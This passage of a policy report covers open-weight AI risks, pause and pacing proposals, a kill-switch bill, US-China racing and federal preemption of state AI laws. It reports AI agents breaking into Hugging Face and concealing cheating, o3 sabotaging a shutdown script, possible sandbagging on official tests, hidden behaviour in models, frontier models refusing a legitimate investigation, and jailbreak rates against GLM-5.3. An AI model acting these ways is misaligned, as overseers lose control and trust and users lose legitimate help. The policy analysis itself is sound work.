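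There is good evidence that GLM-5.3 added to the cyber capabilities already available. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but the same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models.

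Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others reached broadly similar conclusions. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model.

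Harm outside the laboratory is harder to establish. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers rarely disclose their tools and developers receive no records from privately run models. The House committees describe an attacker who breached several South Korean banks around the start of October using an open-source Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear whether the attacker would have failed without it.

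Open models also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. American frontier models refused to help because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

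The 2024 estimate that marginal risk was low assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They still have a head start, but it has shrunk. AISI found that leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3. A large software company can fix many flaws in half a year, but a small water utility may not install the fixes. The marginal risk is probably no longer low, though nobody has measured how many additional break-ins this means.

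### A biological case: gpt-oss

Much of the information a novice would need to make a dangerous virus is already public, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding it. The main obstacles are laboratory skill and materials, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

OpenAI carried out something close to a marginal risk analysis before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated a well-funded attacker by training the model to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it a web browser. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better than existing open models, which contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI was judging its own product, but the method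 was right because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into.

Written tests may also overstate the danger. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and it can't show how much late-2026 models would help a novice, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

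The evidence of added risk is therefore weaker in biology than in hacking, but defence is much harder. A company can patch a flaw in days, sometimes with help from the model that found it, whereas a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Legislators could reasonably act on weaker evidence in biology than they would demand for hacking.

Biology also has a more promising safeguard. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from a model's training data and found that the model still lacked this knowledge after a good deal of retraining meant to restore it. The model could still use the missing facts if given them in a document. The same approach is unlikely to work for hacking, because a model needs much the same knowledge to repair a software flaw as to exploit it.

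### From the letter to Meta to the Action Plan

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days the full model was online for anyone to download. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023). They listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations as possible harms. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, says that Meta's vetting of researchers appeared to have been minimal.

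VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that open-source advocates saw the letter as a threat to their whole field. The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later, Meta deliberately made Llama 2 openly available.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for a report on open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a public consultation in February 2024 with *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), followed in July and weighed whether to restrict the most capable open models, monitor them and prepare to respond, or simply promote openness.

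In 2024, NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models because it concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This was sensible given how little anyone had measured by then, but it relied on the government continuing to collect evidence. CAISI did so in summer 2026, when its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared three weeks after that model's release. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, which leaves the 2024 policy without its most important part.

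In January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek changed the politics of open-weight models by releasing R1, which rivalled the best American models and reportedly cost far less to build. American technology shares fell sharply. Until then, the obvious objection to restricting open models was that it would hurt American start-ups and researchers. Opponents of restrictions could now add that users would switch to Chinese models.

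Congress focused on where a model came from. A bipartisan June 2025 bill would have kept Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. CyberScoop reported that the House China committee had called DeepSeek's website and app a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering. That concern applies to the website and app, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own computers need not send anything to China.

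In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration strongly supported open models, citing their value for innovation and for American influence abroad. The plan left the decision to release to developers and proposed cheaper access to computing for start-ups and academics. The administration has mostly kept to this position. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the administration's August 2026 framework for voluntary testing exempts American open models entirely.

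### The House chairs' case against Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

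The chairs had already acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation. Their security case combines several complaints, some stronger than others.

One concern is dependence on Chinese models. The chairs compare them to Huawei equipment, which spread through rural American phone networks because it was cheap, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The report argues that Chinese developers sell below cost with state support, and that some have begun to demand separate agreements from large commercial users. But its foreword says that replacing a model can take months of work, which is a much smaller problem than replacing Huawei equipment was. A company can also keep using a version it has already downloaded, under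 the old terms.

The chairs also warn that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is plausible, since nobody can predict a model's future behaviour by inspecting its billions of weights. It is a good reason to keep such models away from power grids until someone has tested them thoroughly, but a weaker reason to worry about lower-stakes uses such as managing restaurant inventories.

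A third complaint is that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Uren notes that Dean Ball doubted distillation could explain the performance of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, even though his employer, OpenAI, stands to gain from the accusation.

Finally, the report points to the hacking abilities of GLM-5.3. These are probably the most serious danger, but they have little to do with Airbnb's customer service, because an attacker can download the model whether or not American companies use it.

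The report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a list of components for AI products, and an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Twelve days later, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members are software companies, which benefit from cheap models.

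### Who argues for what

Developers of open models say that defenders need them as much as attackers do. Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's director of product, Zixuan Li, has said that openness is also how a newcomer wins customers who would hesitate to send their data to China. Nvidia, which also publishes open models, sells the chips that people run them on.

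Many academics want weights because they can't study a model's internal workings without them, and because companies retire closed models that other researchers need to repeat experiments. Academics also have an interest in free research material, and the 25 contributors to the marginal risk paper included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. But not all academics agree. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that the risks of releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits, and looked for other ways to give researchers access.

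Security officials stress that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. Like drug regulators, they have reason to err towards caution. AISI nevertheless lists private hosting, lower cost and safety research among the benefits of release, and its own staff use open-weight models.

Developers of closed models warn most loudly about misuse, and free open-weight models threaten their income. In August 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* treats such warnings as an attempt to hamstring competitors. The commercial motive is real, but CAISI, which sells no models, was also concerned about GLM-5.3.

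### Competition, scrutiny and sovereignty

The competitive benefit is large. A 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Free weights also spare a start-up the cost of training, which Kapoor and colleagues put at around $6 million for Llama 2. (Low prices help attackers as well.)

Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for releasing model weights than it sounds. Outsiders can test an open model however they like, and they have found faults that developers missed. But the weights don't reveal the training data or every hidden behaviour, and a fault found after release remains in every copy that nobody updates.

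Sovereignty here means control over a system one depends on. In June 2026, American export controls cut off public access to two Anthropic models. A hospital in Brazil that ran an open model on its own machines would not have been affected. Security officials worry that released weights cannot be recalled, but this also protects such a user from losing access if the American government, the Chinese government or the developer decides to withdraw the model.

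For most models, these benefits clearly outweigh the added risk. The few difficult cases are models that make a dangerous ability available to people who lacked it. Delaying the release of those models by even several months is valuable if defenders use the time.

### Four rules and a model published abroad

A Chinese company trained GLM-5.3 and released it online, so the proposed American rules could have applied mainly to Americans.

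A US ban on publication would not have applied to Z.ai. Congress could forbid Americans to host or use the model, but criminals would get it elsewhere, and the next company in Hugging Face's position would lose a useful tool. A publication ban would be more effective against a dangerous American model, provided no foreign equivalent existed. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The chips needed to train the next model are an obvious candidate because they can't be downloaded.

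Under staged release, trusted defenders get a model before everyone else. Z.ai did this voluntarily, giving selected security partners controlled access and holding back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks is long enough to fix some urgent flaws, but not for most organisations to install the fixes. Defenders had a head start of nearly five months with Mythos Preview because Anthropic never published its weights. Congress could require a similar delay from American developers, but it would need Beijing's cooperation to delay Chinese releases. Such cooperation is conceivable, since Uren reports that China was considering its own export restrictions.

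A test before release can at least provide a warning. Moonshot gave British and American testers access to Kimi K3 before publishing its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the planned release. Testing an American model could do more, because the government could ask for changes before release. The administration asks for tests of closed models but exempts open ones, which seems backwards because companies can withdraw only the closed ones. To be useful, a test would also have to include retraining the model the way hostile experts would, as OpenAI's did, because the original safeguards may be removed within a week.

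A procurement bar is the easiest of the four to enforce, because the government can write it into contracts. It would reduce the risk that a Chinese model misbehaves inside a federal system. But contractors may not know which model they are using, since anyone can modify a model, rename it and build it into another product. The bar therefore depends on the component lists that the House chairs also propose. It would not stop an attacker who has a copy of GLM-5.3. The American open-weight alternative that the chairs want would not either, and it would give attackers a second model to choose from if it were equally good at hacking and no better protected.

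## Slowing or pausing development, and the argument from competition with China

Rules on releasing a model do not stop its developer from training the next one, so some legislators and researchers want to limit development itself. Their proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a limit on the pace of research. In Congress, nearly all of these proposals face the objection that China would take the lead.

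### Five ways to slow down

People use the word "pause" for proposals that require governments to measure quite different things.

| Proposal | What it does | What someone would measure | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Bans training above a set level | Operations used in each training run | Inspectors with access to chip records |
| Conditional pause | Stops a developer at a danger sign until it meets a safety condition | Test results, and progress on the condition | Evaluators inside the company |
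| Emergency stop | Switches off one model or halts its training | The harm it threatens, and how long a shutdown takes | Officials, through logs and drills |
| Limit on data centres | Caps new sites or their power supply | Megawatts and chips | Planning authorities, grid operators, satellites |
| Pacing | Lets development continue below a set speed | Growth in capabilities, or computing spent on research | Evaluators and auditors of computing records |

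A limit on data centres is the easiest to check, because it is hard to hide a site that uses as much electricity as a city. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. But such a limit is crude, because it would block sites meant for running hospital software as well as those meant for training AI models. It also would not restrict chips already in use or prevent improvements in training methods.

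A moratorium on training would be hard to enforce because satellite images can't show whether chips are training a model or running one for customers. A ban on superintelligence would be even harder to enforce, because regulators would have to guess which projects might lead to something nobody has built yet.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment was already weak because Anthropic itself judged whether they had.

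At the "Rogue AI" hearing, Kokotajlo proposed pacing AI development by limiting the share of computing that companies use for research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing for AI research and development, and suggested reducing this to, for example, 10 percent. The companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Auditors could check this from computing records, though a company might relabel ordinary experiments as safety research. A percentage cap also weakens as a company grows. Going from 50 to 10 percent cuts research computing to a fifth, but a company that doubled its total computing every year would return to the original amount in about two years and four months. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing would avoid this.

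Pacing could also limit capabilities directly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. A regulator could allow one doubling a year instead. But a developer can't be sure before training how capable a model will be, and would have a reason to make it do badly on the official test.

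### From an open letter to a Senate bill

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, verifiable by outsiders, on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. That July, at a hearing where two of the letter's signatories testified, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a pause was not going to happen.

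In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a statement against building superintelligence. It called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement did not cover existing AI, which probably made it easier to sign than a call for a general pause. It did not specify who would decide when the conditions had been met.

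The heads of leading developers came closer to this position in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He added that progress would "still seem fast". Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk also supported the idea.

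Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race made the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. An equal speed limit would tend to keep the leader in front. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rule, though it doesn't show that the rule would be wrong. Leaving the matter to the companies is also a problem because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could break antitrust law.

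In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Kokotajlo had suggested testing companies' promises to slow down by checking the trend towards automated AI research, which he said would bend downwards if they really did so. METR's November estimate showed little sign of a slowdown.

In Congress, Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, and John Kennedy was preparing a "kill switch" bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move. Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." According to Newsweek, Sanders declared a national emergency over AI after the midterms and again called for a pause on advanced systems.

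### What a kill switch would do

Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill would have left developers to decide when to use the switch, so it would not have slowed development. Even this modest requirement divided Republicans. Rand Paul blocked the bill in September, and Bolt (2026) took his side in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

A developer can already switch off a model that runs on its own computers, if it notices a reason to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to conceal their cheating, so better monitoring might have helped more than a switch. A switch also has to work when the model interferes with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight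 model can also remove the switch. Regular drills in which an inspector times the shutdown would make Kennedy's requirement more useful.

If the government can order the stop, a law also has to say when. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Thresholds like these limit arbitrary orders. But the Hugging Face breach caused far less harm than that, so to block a model under this bill, officials would have had to show that the same agents threatened far greater harm.

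### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

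The case looks difficult to win. Under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, though the state's supreme court has let an organisation count staff time it diverted to fighting the practice. Judges are also reluctant to run complicated economic policy by court order. A judge who granted the request would have to define "most advanced" and supervise five companies' research without an agency's staff. Executives who see their warnings used as evidence may also stop giving them.

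### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and the discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement.

Much of the draft combines policies that Congress has debated separately: published safety frameworks, incident reports, government testing before deployment, a power to block dangerous models, and liability for some harm to third parties.

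The new element is a power for CAISI, the government's testing centre, to make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could therefore use either approach to pacing described above. It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Under the wording, companies specify the bounds, so the strength of this power depends a good deal on whether CAISI can reject lenient ones.

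"Meaningful" oversight also needs a definition. Suppose 10,000 agents each propose one change an hour to a company's training software, and 100 engineers must approve them all. Each engineer would have 36 seconds per change, yet the company could truthfully report that a human approved everything. A rule to prevent this would have to limit the number of changes per reviewer, or require people to understand and choose the main experiments themselves.

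The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost at once. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes them as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, and CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards.

But 18 months is five doublings at METR's estimated rate. If the trend held, time horizons would grow from the 27 hours that the best public models reached in November to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The delay also matters for the rule on human oversight. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn told senators in September that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Kokotajlo's forecast was similar. If the draft became law in July 2027, most of its rules would start in January 2029. An interim cap on research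 computing could start much sooner, since companies already know how much computing they use.

### The argument from competition with China

Opponents of a slowdown usually leave part of their argument unstated. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country is most powerful.
2. China would not slow down if the United States did.
3. An American slowdown would therefore give China the lead.
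4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that the slowdown avoids.

How much power a lead brings depends on what AI can do. A country whose models are six months ahead at hacking has a real but temporary advantage. A lead would matter far more if AI systems began improving themselves, because a small head start could grow quickly. But developers would also be most likely to lose control of the systems at that point. Anyone who thinks a few months could decide the contest because of self-improvement should also think racing is unusually dangerous.

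Senators at the 30 September hearing disagreed about how China would behave. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let AI agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so closely.

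Gallego is probably right that Beijing would not tolerate uncontrolled agents at home. But a government can restrict what agents do and still push its companies to build better ones. Ernst's prediction is plausible if America stops alone, but it does not cover how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down together.

For years, Chinese officials and scientists have expressed concern about losing control of AI. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. China's cybersecurity standards committee told AI providers to be cautious about models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. But Wasil and Durgin deliberately looked for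 statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection can't show how common these views are.

More recently, the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to defend the claim that China would never slow down. But it doesn't show that China will, and Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models.

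Whether China would take the lead depends on how far behind it is. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

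The comparison covers only two sites, so it leaves out China's other data centres and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Chinese models are also much closer to the frontier than a 14-to-1 computing gap would suggest, since the best open-weight ones are only months behind closed models at hacking.

Suppose that China is six months behind and both countries advance at the same speed. If America slows and China doesn't:

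months until China catches up = 6 ÷ (1 − America's new speed as a share of its old speed)

A complete stop would use up America's lead in six months. At half speed the lead would last a year, and at 80 percent of the old speed it would last 30 months. It could last longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. America could therefore slow down a little, for a while, without falling behind, but it could not safely stop for years on its own if keeping the lead is essential.

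### The choice as a game

Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger avoided by slowing depends partly on who suffers if something goes wrong. A simple two-player game illustrates this. Each country either slows or races, and each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
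| **America slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gains one point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, though both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. America would race even if China did slow down, so Ernst's prediction doesn't affect its choice.

Now suppose that racing can cause an accident, such as a loss of control, in which both countries lose 20 points no matter who caused it. If neither country races, the chance of an accident is zero. A country still gains one point by racing, so racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percentage points, to the chance of an accident.

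| Chance of an accident if one races | If both race | Best choice if the other slows | Best choice if the other races | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Race | Race | Both race |
| 10% | 12% | Slow | Race | Both slow, or both race |
| 10% | 20% | Slow | Slow | Both slow |

If the risk is 10 percent when one country races and 12 percent when both do, the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do. Most of the danger comes from the first country to race, so if China is racing anyway, America adds only 2 points by joining. Ernst's prediction then matters a great deal, and so does a way for each country to check that the other has slowed. If the risks are 10 and 20 percent, America should slow down even if China doesn't.

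The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. If the accident could kill everyone, 20 points is far too small a loss. With a loss of 1,000 points, racing stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as the accident might instead replace America's payoff of 1 with −20. America should then race whenever China does, at any level of risk. But if China slows, America should still slow too if racing would add more than 5 percentage points of risk. Even a strong fear of Chinese dominance can therefore be a reason to seek a joint slowdown that both sides can verify.

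The game leaves out competition between companies within each country, the governments' ability to choose any speed, and their possible disagreement about the risk. It also has only one round, whereas each government could change course if it caught the other cheating, which makes cooperation easier. Inspectors could probably verify limits on large training runs at known data centres, but they would have much more trouble detecting a better algorithm, so either country might get ahead without breaking the agreement.

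## Whether federal law should override state law

Many people who cite competition with China as a reason not to slow AI down also object to state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump argued that American companies could not win the race if fifty states each regulated them differently. He wants Congress to respond with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

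### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. But different rules don't always conflict. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gave them 15 days, a developer could obey both by reporting within 72 hours. Courts sometimes infer that Congress meant to displace state rules even when developers could obey both, but Congress can avoid that dispute by stating in the law whether it overrides them.

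| Kind of preemption | What states may do | Effect on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Exceed a federal minimum | Stricter parts survive and weaker parts give way | Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act |
| Ceiling | Nothing beyond the federal rule | Federal duties replace most of both laws | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| Moratorium | Nothing, though no federal rule exists | Neither state can enforce its law, and nothing replaces it | House text of 2025 |

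Some proposals, such as the June 2026 House draft, combine new federal duties with limits on state law. The draft included a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

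The July FRONTIER Act was narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that it would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for businesses that use AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly cover transparency and incidents, so little of either would remain, though California's whistleblower protection would probably survive. A court might also have to decide whether duties already in force count as "new".

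A federal floor can also cause disputes, because it may be unclear whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only of incidents that injure someone, while federal law allows 72 hours and covers every incident. Congress could avoid the problem by telling courts to compare the laws clause by clause. Developers would then have to report every incident within 72 hours, and those that injure someone within 24.

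### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

The House passed its moratorium on 22 May 2025 as part of a tax and spending bill, by 215 votes to 214. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or systems. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both enacted later that year, would have been unenforceable until 2035. According to the R Street Institute essay on Congress in 2025, Republicans supported the moratorium because legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in four months, most of them in the states. However, most bills never become law.

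Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on broadband money to fit the budget procedure. In the final drafts, only states that accepted part of an extra $500 million would have risked their broadband funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate struck it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

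Preemption had more support in the Senate than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it had clearly lost. Many Republicans still wanted some form of preemption, and in September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on the options. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggested either a general moratorium or preemption limited to subjects such as frontier models and algorithmic bias. He also proposed a federal working group to coordinate with the states. Democrats wanted to preserve state safeguards and judge-made liability law.

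The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, said the hearing was perhaps the last before a markup. But House leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and dropped it after state lawmakers, parents' groups, faith leaders and unions objected, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed his order on 11 December 2025, soon after the attempt through the defence bill failed. The order directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states. As Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, and the order does not claim to. The table combines the order's text (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025) with Bullock's legal objections and later reports of what the agencies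 did.

| Instruction | Main weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department sues states over AI laws | Few federal AI rules exist for state laws to conflict with | Task force created 9 January 2026; it joined a case against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws | The list has no legal force of its own | Missed the 11 March deadline; still unpublished in late April |
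| Commerce withholds leftover broadband money from listed states | Congress did not tie this money to AI policy | No guidance by late June |
| Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard | Its powers cover telecommunications, not AI | Its 90-day clock starts only when Commerce publishes the list |
| Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deception overrides state law | A policy statement normally can't preempt anything | Draft opened for comment on 1 July |
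| White House proposes a law | Congress must pass it | Four-page framework sent on 20 March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) noted that agencies had little time to devise novel policies that would survive in court. The missing list also held up the plan's broadband conditions and communications proceeding, which both depend on it. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised guidance on the broadband money within two months, but states were still waiting at the end of June, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).

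Bullock thought the money was the order's strongest leverage over states. More than $21 billion was at stake, and a state might drop a bill rather than risk years of delay. States could argue in court that Congress never authorized officials to withhold broadband funds over an unrelated policy. In November 2025 a federal court accepted a similar argument against immigration conditions on transport grants. But the broadband statute makes the department's decisions unusually hard to challenge, so the outcome is uncertain.

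The order's exemption for child safety laws applies only to the White House's proposal to Congress, so the department could still sue over such laws or withhold money. Some summaries wrongly say that the order leaves these laws alone.

The order names only Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. A leaked draft had also attacked SB 53 and mocked the idea of catastrophic risk, but Trump's final version omitted both passages. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that two House Republicans later asked Lutnick to put the RAISE Act on the list.

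Colorado's law was the first to be challenged. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. On 27 April the court suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that requires notices to consumers but drops the duty of care.

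The administration was only partly responsible for Colorado's retreat. After about six months of consultation, Polis's working group had proposed a narrower law in March, before xAI sued. Polis, a Democrat, disliked the original law so much that he had supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

The order has not stopped other states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). By early July they had enacted 109 AI laws, though Secure Privacy says this was a slower pace than the year before. White House officials had been calling state legislators to get bills changed, which may explain some of the slowdown. Several law firms have told clients to keep complying with state laws, since only Congress or a court can overturn them.

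### The Senate draft of September 2026

The Senate negotiators' draft would have overridden state AI laws but offered the states' defenders federal safety rules in return. Developers of the most advanced models would have had a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the company could have challenged that decision in federal court.

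Such a bargain would give companies one set of rules and safety advocates powers that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains. But the advocates would have to trust the federal government to use those powers. If an administration chose not to enforce the duty of care, a state attorney general could no longer enforce a state law instead.

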